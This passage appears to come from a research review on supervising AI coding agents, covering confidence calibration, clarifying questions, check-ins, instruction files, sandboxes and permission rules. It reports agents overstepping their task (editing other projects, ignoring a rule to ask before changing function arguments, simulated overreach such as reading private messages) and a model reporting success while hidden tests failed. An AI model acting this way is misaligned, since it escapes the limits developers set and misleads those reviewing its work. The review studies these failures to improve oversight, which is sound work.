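King and colleagues did not include the last row, but it follows from their success rates. The claim-by-claim method was the best calibrated of the four they tested, yet its Brier score was no better than giving the same figure every time. A developer starting on a new project wouldn't know that figure, so the method could still be useful. It was worse at ranking than asking for a confidence figure. Calibration also improved and ranking got worse with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, where calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.11 and AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from the multiplication, which lowers figures that were too high.

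Lin and colleagues similarly found that, across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

The list of claims is probably more useful in an interface than the final percentage. In King and colleagues' example, an agent fixes a loop and gets the expected output from one function, but gives up on the project's test suite because a package won't install. The claim about the loop has one piece of supporting evidence and one "unverified" label. The developer can see from that label that the next step is to get the tests running. King and colleagues' main experiments measured the estimates but not their effect on users, so we don't know whether developers would act on such labels.

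### What people do with a warning

No published experiment seems to have compared developers supervising coding agents with and without a confidence display. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says studies are still needed on how to communicate an agent's uncertainty, and warns that poorly calibrated statements of it may mislead users. The closest evidence comes from studies of people deciding whether to accept an AI's recommendation, a simpler task than supervising an agent.

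Verbal hedges such as "I'm not certain" seem to make people more cautious about everything. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. If an agent hedges in every closing message, the developer may accept less of its correct work without catching more of its mistakes, or she may stop noticing the hedges.

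Even an accurate warning helps only if the person can judge the doubtful case better than the AI can. The same review describes research in which confidence information didn't improve decisions because users struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's top two answers clearly raised their accuracy on the questions it had got right, but made no meaningful difference on the ones it had got wrong. This suggests that a coding agent's warning should give the developer a way to investigate, such as a test to run or a file to open, as well as the agent's preferred answer.

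People also need to recognise when their own checks are inadequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, but found the defect much more often on some tasks than on others.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes comparing the agent's confidence statements with reliability estimates based on its measured performance. For example, an interface might show the developer that an agent's changes to public functions needed later repairs in 7 of 20 cases. This figure doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites evidence that feedback about past performance can influence people more than stated confidence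 does. But the figure would be the same for every change to a public function, so it could prompt her to check the new `list_tasks` closely without showing her that the export script will break.

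## When should the agent ask, and how should it offer alternatives?

An agent that is unsure about a choice can ask the developer before continuing, or show her the other options. Either takes some of her time, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely to save her more time later.

### A rule for asking

The agent should ask when:

chance of a wrong choice × cost of undoing it > cost of the interruption

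Suppose that, in the priority-filter task, there is a 15% chance that changing `list_tasks(user, limit)` to `list_tasks(user, priority, limit)` is wrong, and that a mistake would take 40 minutes to fix. Going ahead without asking would then add an average of 0.15 × 40 = 6 minutes of repair time. Answering a question would take the developer 2 minutes, so the agent should ask.

Suppose the agent estimates the chance of rework at 3%. The expected rework then appears to be only 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 minutes, so the agent makes the change without asking. If the true chance is 15%, then over 100 such decisions the developer will spend 600 minutes on rework to avoid 200 minutes of questions.

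Calibration therefore matters more here than in choosing which changes to review first, because the rule compares the agent's estimate with a fixed threshold, in this case 2 ÷ 40 = 5%. Overconfidence was also the norm in Kaddour and colleagues' tests.

The rule also assumes that the answer will prevent the mistake. If the developer forgets about her nightly export and replies "fine, change it", asking her doesn't prevent it. With these numbers, her answers must prevent at least a third of the mistakes for the questions to be worthwhile. The wording could affect this, because "Does any code outside this repository call `list_tasks`?" is more likely to remind her of the export than "May I update `list_tasks`?"

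### What an interruption costs

The 2 minutes should include the time the developer needs to get back to what she was doing. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) studied interruptions by a programming assistant that offers help unprompted. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of the assistant each time. One version only answered requests. Another also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but had a visible cursor and kept its conversations next to the relevant lines.

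On a seven-point scale, the students rated the version that only answered at 1.6 for disruption, the one that intervened at 4.6 and the one with the visible cursor at 3.8. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The students understood the assistant's responses faster when it took the initiative (about 19 seconds instead of 35), but they didn't finish their programs any sooner.

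Of 398 unprompted interventions, the students used 53%, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They engaged with 73% of the interventions that came after they changed several lines and 67% of those that came after they ran the program. Long pauses were a bad time to intervene, because a student who had stopped typing was often thinking hard. An agent should probably hold non-urgent questions until the developer finishes a piece of work.

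These students were writing code themselves, using GPT-4, an older model. A developer who has handed over a whole task may be in a meeting or busy with another agent, and the agent working on her task may be unable to detect when she reaches a convenient break.

### How often to stop for a check

Agents also make mistakes when they aren't especially uncertain, so an agent could pause at intervals and let the user confirm the work so far. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of where to place those pauses.

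In an initial study, eight people supervised agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the result was wrong, they usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end.

The model adds up the time this takes. Suppose the user checks after *n* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of being right. The chance that the first mistake is at step *m* is:

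p^(m−1) × (1 − p)

She then inspects *m* steps and explains one correction, and the agent redoes *n* − *m* + 1 steps. The model weights the time this takes by the chance of each *m* and adds the time for the check. A program finds the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. Each step can have its own *p*, so the checks can be closer together where the agent is less reliable.

If an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 12-step run and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps. If she checks after step 4, it has to redo 3. But if the mistake is at step 12, the earlier check saves no work.

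Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with only a final check. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The time fell by 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the intermediate checks made the task take 4.5% longer.

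The average time saving is probably too high for ordinary use. Six of each participant's seven runs contained a planted mistake, and the comparison of times seems to include only those six. At the accuracy the researchers assumed for their agents, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and in those the extra checks would only add time. The researchers also assumed that one mistake spoils every later step and that users notice it when they check. But coding agents often repair their own mistakes, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers they were asked to check. The study is good evidence for checking early in long, error-prone tasks, but it doesn't show how many check-ins a coding run needs.

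### When an answer still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly information loses its value by removing one piece from an agent's instructions and supplying it partway through the run. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, on short tasks that involved calling various software tools.

| When the agent got the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
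|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce needs to ask almost at once. When the missing information was a constraint, late clarification still helped in Gulati and colleagues' code-repair tests. The success rate was 81% if the agent learned the constraint early, 68% if it learned it 90% of the way through, and 56% if it never did. These results don't support their claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. There were only 18 code-repair tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern is plausible, though, because an agent that learns late that `list_tasks` must keep its arguments can revise one edit, whereas an agent that has built the wrong feature has to start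 again.

When the agents could choose when to ask, they did not ask early. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Do coding agents notice what is missing?

An agent can apply the rule for asking only if it notices that it has a choice to make. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested this with a version of SWE-bench Verified that left details out of the instructions. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they interacted with a simulated user about incomplete instructions, their results improved by up to 74% over working alone.

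*SWE-chat* (2026), which introduced a collection of coding sessions from real use, reports that agents such as Claude Code stop to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. That isn't necessarily too low, since many turns need no question. But developers in Tang and colleagues' study often had to correct agents that had misread their intentions, so some useful questions probably went unasked.

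Newer models can benefit a lot from asking questions when told to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request, questions a simulated client with no set limit, and then builds the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every test. Two of the nine models also did the tasks without asking anything and with the complete requirements.

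| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

The gain from asking is large, but the study's design exaggerates it. The tests require particular inputs and outputs, which the agent may have to learn from the client. An agent that can't ask will therefore often fail even if its software is otherwise good. Unlike real developers, who forget things, the simulated client had access to every requirement, never became impatient, and had a second model checking its replies. The agents were also instructed to clarify important details, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed missing details on their own.

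Li and colleagues also had each agent answer questions about what the client wanted, in a separate run so that this couldn't influence the code. Depending on the model, the software met 86–91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, but only 34–68% of those it had explained wrongly. Having an agent restate the job before it starts would therefore be useful, since the developer can correct a wrong statement in seconds. However, in 6–8% of cases, the agent explained a requirement correctly and still failed to meet it.

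An agent can ask too many questions. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of clarification skills, penalises redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. The options attached to a question can also steer the developer. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a case study of agents optimising low-level code, 24 of the agents' 35 structured questions included an option to stop or accept the current state. In the turning points the study examined, the large improvements came after the human rejected a supposed limit or directed the agent to another part of the system. One project can't show how common this is, but it is a good reason to let the developer type an answer that isn't on the list.

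### Planning together

An editable plan is a list of proposed steps that the developer can reword, reorder, delete or add to before the agent starts. It lets her correct several misunderstandings at once, including some that the agent would never have asked about. For the priority filter, she might change "edit the service file" to "edit the service file without changing the arguments of `list_tasks`", delete the package install, and add a pause before the tests. However, the agent may not follow her edits unless the surrounding program enforces them.

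In the largest study of this kind of interface, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent in a simulated environment on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers examined the effect of involving the user at each stage.

Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and fix mistakes during execution, which improved the results. But it also made some plans worse, added to people's mental load and left them less confident in their decisions. It also did not help them trust the agent only when it was right. He and colleagues suggest this was because the agent's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong.

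The developer can fix a bad step in a plan only if she recognises it, as with a trace. A plan would be easier to check if it stated choices such as the change to `list_tasks`, along with the alternatives.

### Offering alternatives inside the code

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, designed a way to do this for code completion. The name is short for "human-in-the-loop decoding", where decoding is the process by which a model picks one token after another. HiLDe works as follows:

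1. A code model writes a suggestion and records the other likely tokens at each position.
2. For each alternative token, the same model writes out the rest of that line.
3. A second model explains how the new line differs from the original and labels the difference significant, minor or incorrect. It also scores its importance from 0 to 1.
4. HiLDe combines these scores with the first model's uncertainty and highlights the few places where an alternative would matter.
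5. If the programmer chooses an alternative, the first model writes ten versions of the code that follows, and HiLDe keeps the one closest to the original.

The third step is meant to avoid needless highlights like those that participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study ignored. When a programmer is about to store passwords using a weak hashing method, HiLDe highlights that method, and the programmer can open a list of stronger ones with a short explanation of each.

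Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, did two short tasks with HiLDe and two with a baseline assistant. The baseline used the same code model and offered up to five complete solutions, without highlights or explanations. The researchers chose tasks that tended to produce insecure code but did not tell participants to focus on security.

| Measure | Baseline | HiLDe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 3.89 | 2.67 |
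| Deliberate security repairs, all participants | 12 | 30 |
| Average time before accepting a suggestion | 36 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Average time per task | 396 seconds | 515 seconds |

Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe, a statistically significant difference. They also took longer on each task, though that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). This is some of the best evidence that an interface can help people catch a model's mistakes. But the researchers had tuned HiLDe's prompt towards security, so some of the benefit may come from pointing people to security problems rather than from the alternatives.

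HiLDe did not make people noticeably less confident, although their code still contained several vulnerabilities on average. Its effect on trust is unclear because the paper is inconsistent. The text reports higher trust in AI-generated code with HiLDe, but gives averages of 3.39 with HiLDe and 3.72 with the baseline.

A list of alternatives can also mislead people if the right answer isn't on it. In one task, the program had to refuse files outside a particular folder. Participants using HiLDe often picked a safer check from the list, but none used the function that would also have stopped an attacker from bypassing that check with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. One participant using the baseline fixed the check completely with the help of outside documentation. The baseline's complete solutions had a different drawback, because several participants saw the same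 pattern in more than one of them and took the repetition as a sign that the pattern was correct.

HiLDe's users worked on short pieces of code, so we don't know how well the method would work for an agent that edits many files. The general idea suits the priority filter well. The agent could offer two versions of the function:

- `list_tasks(user, priority, limit)`: existing calls with two arguments will change their meaning.
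- `list_tasks(user, limit, priority=None)`: existing calls will keep working.

The developer could pick the second option without remembering her export script. An agent that can describe the consequences this clearly may not need to ask, because the second option is safer and has almost no downside. Questions are more useful when the options involve a real trade-off or depend on something only the developer knows.

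### Should better agents ask less?

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into agents that consult people. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), the position paper that proposed control points, Wang and colleagues argue that the field concentrates too much on what agents can do alone. They describe a "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains further, and the next attempt reveals another misunderstanding. They want researchers to measure and train for collaboration directly, because they doubt that training agents to finish tasks alone will make them better collaborators.

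The opposing view is that this problem will shrink as models improve, and that interruptions undermine the main benefit of an agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that an agent that needs no human intervention frees the developer for other work, and that some people advocate running several such agents in parallel. Questions reduce the number of agents a developer can run at once. In the earlier fan-out example, an agent worked for 12 minutes and then needed 3 minutes of attention, so the developer could run five. If each agent also asks one question per run that takes 2 minutes to answer, it needs 5 minutes of attention, and she can run only 12 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3.4.

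Wang and colleagues reply that people will still have decisions to make even if AI writes nearly all the code, because many decisions depend on personal taste, an organisation's practices or information that only one person has. Their argument is persuasive for decisions of that kind, though it is not an experimental result.

The rule for asking suggests that each side is right about some choices. As agents improve, they will make fewer wrong choices about ordinary code and may also repair mistakes faster, so fewer questions will be worth asking. Greater skill helps much less with choices that depend on facts the agent can't see. A better model might be more likely to suspect that another program calls `list_tasks`, but it would still need access to the other repository or an answer from the developer to find out.

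## How can a user set limits that the agent keeps to?

A developer who already knows what the agent must not do can set limits in advance instead of waiting for it to ask. Before the priority-filter run, she might decide that the agent must not install packages without her approval or change the arguments of `list_tasks`. She can write these limits in an instruction file, turn them into enforced rules, or run the agent in a sandbox. The agent can ignore an instruction file but not a program that refuses its commands, though programs are much worse than models at working out what she meant.

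### Three kinds of limit on one task

| | Instruction file | Enforced rule | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Don't change the arguments of public functions. Ask before installing packages." | The surrounding program refuses every install command | The agent runs on a virtual machine that can't reach the sites that host packages |
| What applies it | The model, when it reads and interprets the text | The program around the model | The operating system or virtual machine |
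| How it fails | The model overlooks the sentence or reads it differently from the developer | The agent gets the same result through an action that the rule doesn't cover | The agent does harm with the access it needs for the task |
| Upkeep | Quick to write, but someone must revise it as the project changes, and the model has to process it on every run | Someone must list the commands, paths and exceptions | Someone must open up new access when a task needs it |

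A limit on installing packages is easy to enforce, because a program can recognise most install commands. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that Claude Code already offers "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for tools, commands, file paths and web domains, and that OpenAI's Codex combines fixed rules with a sandbox.

The function is harder to protect. The agent has to edit the service file to add the filter, so locking the file would block the task, and a sandbox would allow both good and bad edits. To enforce this limit, the developer needs an automated check, such as a script that compares every public function and its arguments before and after each edit. Claude Code can run a script like this automatically through a feature called hooks, but someone has to write the script for each project, which takes much longer than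 stating the limit in a sentence.

### Do agents follow instruction files?

In real projects, agents seem to follow somewhat more than half of the instructions that researchers can check. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while those files were in place. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a small script for each to test whether a commit complied. Of these instructions, 2,053 had an acceptable script and at least one relevant commit.

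The average compliance rate across instructions was 59.8%, but few instructions were close to it. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none.

This all-or-nothing pattern is partly a result of thin data. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. Still, among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were at one of these extremes. Faulty scripts may also contribute. When a researcher checked 94 of them, 27 didn't correctly test what the instruction asked for. The most common fault was treating an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which can make a script fail every commit it checks. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found nothing relevant, which pushes the rate up. The 60% is therefore a rough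 figure. The study also didn't compare these agents with agents that had no file, so some of the "followed" instructions may describe what the agent would have done anyway.

Agents followed instructions about coding details more often than instructions about testing (64% against 49%), and this difference remained when the researchers left out instructions with little evidence. The study couldn't cover instructions that leave no mark on the files, such as Voria and colleagues' example of "Run the linter" (a linter is a program that checks code for common faults). "Ask before installing packages" would also leave no mark, so the study provides little evidence about whether agents consult people when a file tells them to.

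Shortening configuration files or resolving conflicts between them may not help much. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that neither file size nor conflicts between files made a detectable difference to how often an agent followed one simple instruction. Compliance did tend to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session. The paper recommends hooks that repeat the rule partway through the session, and automatic checks for rules that must hold. The instruction was deliberately trivial, so these results may not apply to harder ones.

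### Do the files improve the work?

Instruction files have little measurable effect on whether agents complete their tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents with four models on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file. The success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the file, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Agents did slightly worse with files they had generated themselves than with no file, and significantly worse than with the developers' files. The files also increased the cost of a run by over 20% on average, because agents explored and tested more.

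*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 real tasks. The files made no measurable difference to correctness, and the data ruled out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 points. Agents failed because they designed features badly or connected the parts wrongly, not because they lacked project facts that a file could have supplied.

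These results are a good reason not to write long descriptions of a repository for the agent, but they are weaker evidence against using the file to set limits. A sentence about `list_tasks` might not raise the agent's pass rate but still stop it from breaking the nightly export. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the agent can't learn elsewhere, such as unusual coding practices, and they report that agents generally followed the instructions. That sounds more favourable than Voria and colleagues' 60%, but much of their evidence concerns whether agents used the tools that a file named, which is probably one of the easier instructions to follow.

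An agent can also apply a written instruction too broadly. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a one-page rules file and a series of tasks on small web services, then ran hidden tests on the results. One rule required certain requests to carry a key that lets the server recognise repeats. Under another, the agent had to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement. Codex added the key to routes where the task hadn't asked for it. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the rules file but only 67.7% with it. No other agent's score changed by as much as 2.5 percentage points.

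Codex's own tests passed, and it reported success. Its reading was defensible, as Dhuri accepts. Dhuri also wrote both the file and the tests, and each task was run only once, so we don't know how often Codex would do this again. But the case illustrates a practical problem with written limits. The developer doesn't know how a given model will interpret a sentence until she sees the result, and a different model may interpret it differently.

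### What enforced rules and sandboxes miss

Three of Dhuri's agents also met boundaries such as a route that the documentation marked "do not use". They rarely tried to cross them, and a gate (a filter outside the model that works from a fixed list) blocked every forbidden request they made. For most of these boundaries, a scripting error meant that Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate, so the experiment can't show whether the file alone would have stopped anything. When the agents had no gate and a neutral file without such rules, they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

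A gate can block only the actions someone has listed. One alternative is to write broader rules, such as "never delete anything", and use a model to determine which actions they cover. Yan built a program that does this for the tools an agent can call. A language model labels what each tool can do, based on its name, description and input format, and the program applies the user's rule for that label.

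In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When it referred uncertain cases to the user, the misses fell to 11% and the unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The model also labelled some of the harder tools differently when it classified them again. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The program enforces the rule strictly, but which tools the rule applies to still depends on a model's labels, which brings back some of the unreliability of the instruction file.

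A sandbox enforces limits without depending on anyone's interpretation of them. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent works on a virtual machine and a network filter lets it reach only a short list of trusted sites. A script of about 100 lines starts the machine. If package sites aren't on the list, the agent can't download packages from them, whatever command it tries. Winninger presents this part as a working sketch and did not test it.

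Developers are more willing to grant an agent's requests when it works in a sandbox. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled environment. This makes sense for commands that might damage the machine, but less so for changes to the code, because the finished code leaves the sandbox. If the agent changes `list_tasks` on an isolated machine, the nightly export will still break once the developer adopts the change.

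### Building limits into the code

Winninger argues that prompts are only advice and that tools should enforce conventions by blocking bad code from running. Type checkers, for example, verify that each function gets the kind of value it declares, and other tools make the same check while the program runs.

This would help with the priority filter. Suppose the project's conventions require the agent to declare that a priority can only be "low", "medium" or "high", and a tool checks this at run time. After the agent changes the function, the export script still calls `list_tasks(user, 50)`, but now it stops with an error because 50 isn't a valid priority. The developer finds out about the broken export that night instead of a week later.

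Winninger tested whether strict conventions make bad code easier to spot. He used two versions of a 500-line Python program that behaved identically. One followed ordinary conventions, and the other used narrow types, data that can't be changed after it's created, and rules written next to the functions they govern. Each version contained 11 planted flaws that the normal tests didn't detect. A small language model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed one function at a time by answering several specific questions about it. In half of the conditions, it could also use a tool to look up the documentation for related code.

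| | Flaws found | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 100% |
| Ordinary code, with the documentation tool | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 100% |
| Strict code | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 88.9% |
| Strict code, with the documentation tool | 10 of 11 (90.9%) | 95.7% |

The rise from 54.5% to 90.9% represents four more flaws found, and the documentation tool alone accounts for three of them on ordinary code. The result also depends heavily on how the model reviews the code. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a single general prompt, the small model found 5 of 8 flaws in ordinary code without the tool and only 4 of 8 in strict code with it. Winninger reports this himself and calls the whole experiment preliminary.

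The experiment had no human reviewers. Placing each rule beside the function it governs may help a small model with a short context window, and may help a tired developer for similar reasons, but the experiment did not test this. It is also unclear how much the strict conventions would hinder the agent that writes the code.

### Hedwig: limits that adapt to the developer

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, doubt that developers always know in advance what rules they want, because people often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while. They surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. But the developers didn't want constant interruptions, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

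Hedwig is a command-line coding agent that combines written rules with a policy it learns from the developer's decisions. It works as follows:

1. The developer types a rule in ordinary language. Hedwig classifies it either as a hard constraint, which the program enforces, or as behavioural guidance, which goes to the model as text. In the paper's example, "never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a hard constraint, and a request to reuse existing helper functions becomes guidance.
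2. Hedwig shows her this interpretation, and she confirms it before it takes effect.
3. While she works, Hedwig records what she approves, refuses and corrects. It stores her corrections as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later prompts.
4. When the model proposes an action, the program first checks it against the hard constraints. A classifier then scores the action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, her past approvals and refusals, and the model's stated confidence.
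5. The score leads to one of three outcomes. Hedwig carries out the action silently, carries it out and flags it for later inspection, or stops to ask.
6. Her answer adjusts the classifier, so similar actions will score higher or lower next time.

The classifier uses logistic regression, which in its standard form calculates:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

The x values are the features, each w is the weight Hedwig has learned for that feature, and b is a constant. In the paper's demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently and those below 0.20 caused a pause. A routine edit with z = 2.5 would score 0.92 and run silently. A change to `list_tasks` with z = −1.5 would score 0.18, so Hedwig would pause and prompt the developer. An action with z = 0 would score 0.5 and go ahead with a line in the summary. Because the middle band is wide, Hedwig often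 reports a doubtful action only after taking it. That is acceptable for an edit the developer can reverse, but not for installing a package that has already run its own code.

The developer can inspect the weights and withdraw trust from one kind of change, such as changes to the API, without resetting everything else. The end-of-session summary separates pauses the program required from those the model initiated, so she can see whether her rules are too strict or the model had high uncertainty.

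The largest change in the demonstration was that the classifier gave more weight to the model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide in the studies of overconfidence described earlier. The weight on risky types of change also moved in an unexpected direction. According to the paper's key, training on a cautious developer who refuses API changes moved that weight towards automatic approval, and training on a permissive developer moved it towards asking for approval. Either the key has the signs reversed or other features compensated.

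Learning from approvals is also risky if the approvals were careless. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and a third of their respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. If the developer approves five API changes without checking them, Hedwig will treat those approvals as evidence that she trusts the agent with the API.

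### How Hedwig performed

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two tasks much like the running example. Each agent added a summary feature to a small task-list service and then gave it an optional priority filter. This took 11 write operations.

The developers were simulated, one cautious and the other permissive. Hedwig started with 20 invented decisions from each, repeated three times, while Claude Code got the same preferences as sentences in a `CLAUDE.md` file. A separate model labelled which operations should have led to a check-in. It labelled four for the cautious developer (two new public functions and two changes to the arguments of existing ones) and none for the permissive developer.

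| System and developer | Check-ins | Required check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code with written rules, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code with no rules, judged as cautious | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None required | 4 |
| Claude Code with written rules, permissive | 0 | None required | 0 |

Claude Code did not ask before either of the two changes to function arguments, even though its file told it to ask every time. This is the same kind of mistake as the unapproved change to `list_tasks`, and here the developer had written the rule down. Hedwig flagged both changes, but it interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. Shukla and colleagues estimate that an extra check-in takes two seconds, which is optimistic if the developer has to understand the change before answering.

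The comparison is only an illustration, as the paper acknowledges. It rests on a single run, and Hedwig had the advantage of its invented history. The count also leaves out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts. No real developer took part, so the test shows when Hedwig pauses but not whether anyone would use the pause to stop a bad change. If the developer can already put the limits into words, a hook that checks function arguments would probably catch the same two changes without any learning.

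### What people choose when they write the rules

Yan tested whether people get better protection by writing their own rules. In the study, 113 people in the United States without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

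One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
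|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked significantly less than people who approved every action, but the difference from the model-review group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All groups got most of the necessary work done (94% when people approved every action and 97% with model review). The rules reduced the number of requests, but the small amount of time saved could be due to chance.

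The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to decide on 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions during the day. They approved 133 and blocked the other 33%. The firm rules, "allow" and "never", applied to the remaining 46 actions and blocked 31 of them (67%). People who choose "never" may be more careful, so this difference doesn't prove that firm rules would have protected everyone.

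Choosing "ask" can be sensible, because a rule against spending money would block the airport ride that the user had requested as well as the lounge pass. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach, which they couldn't have known in advance.

Some of the overreach was also harmless or even welcome. All 31 people whose rules made the assistant ask before calling the airport to confirm the flight allowed the call. The experiment therefore measures whether people kept the assistant to its task, not how much harm they prevented.

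Developers supervising coding agents may behave differently, since they know the tools better and face real consequences. But the lesson about firm rules probably applies to them too. If the rule is "Ask before installing a package", the developer has to decide in the middle of other work. The developer can decide in advance with "Never install a package, and use the standard library instead", though some tasks will then fail or take longer.

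### Permitted, but not part of the task

An agent's permissions are usually much broader than its task, so it can make changes the developer didn't ask for without breaking a rule. Two of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees saw this happen. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. The other found that an agent with full permissions created extra files and edited the README.

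Narrower permissions help with some of this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents wanted finer-grained controls over permissions or resources, and one wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. If the developer of the task service allows edits only to the handler, the service file and the tests, the agent can't rewrite the README, but it can still change `list_tasks`, which is in the service file.

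A reviewing model can compare each action with the task, which a fixed permission can't do. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model was given the user's request, and it referred all seven cases of overreach to the participant, along with three necessary actions. It made each decision only once, for a scripted day, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach.

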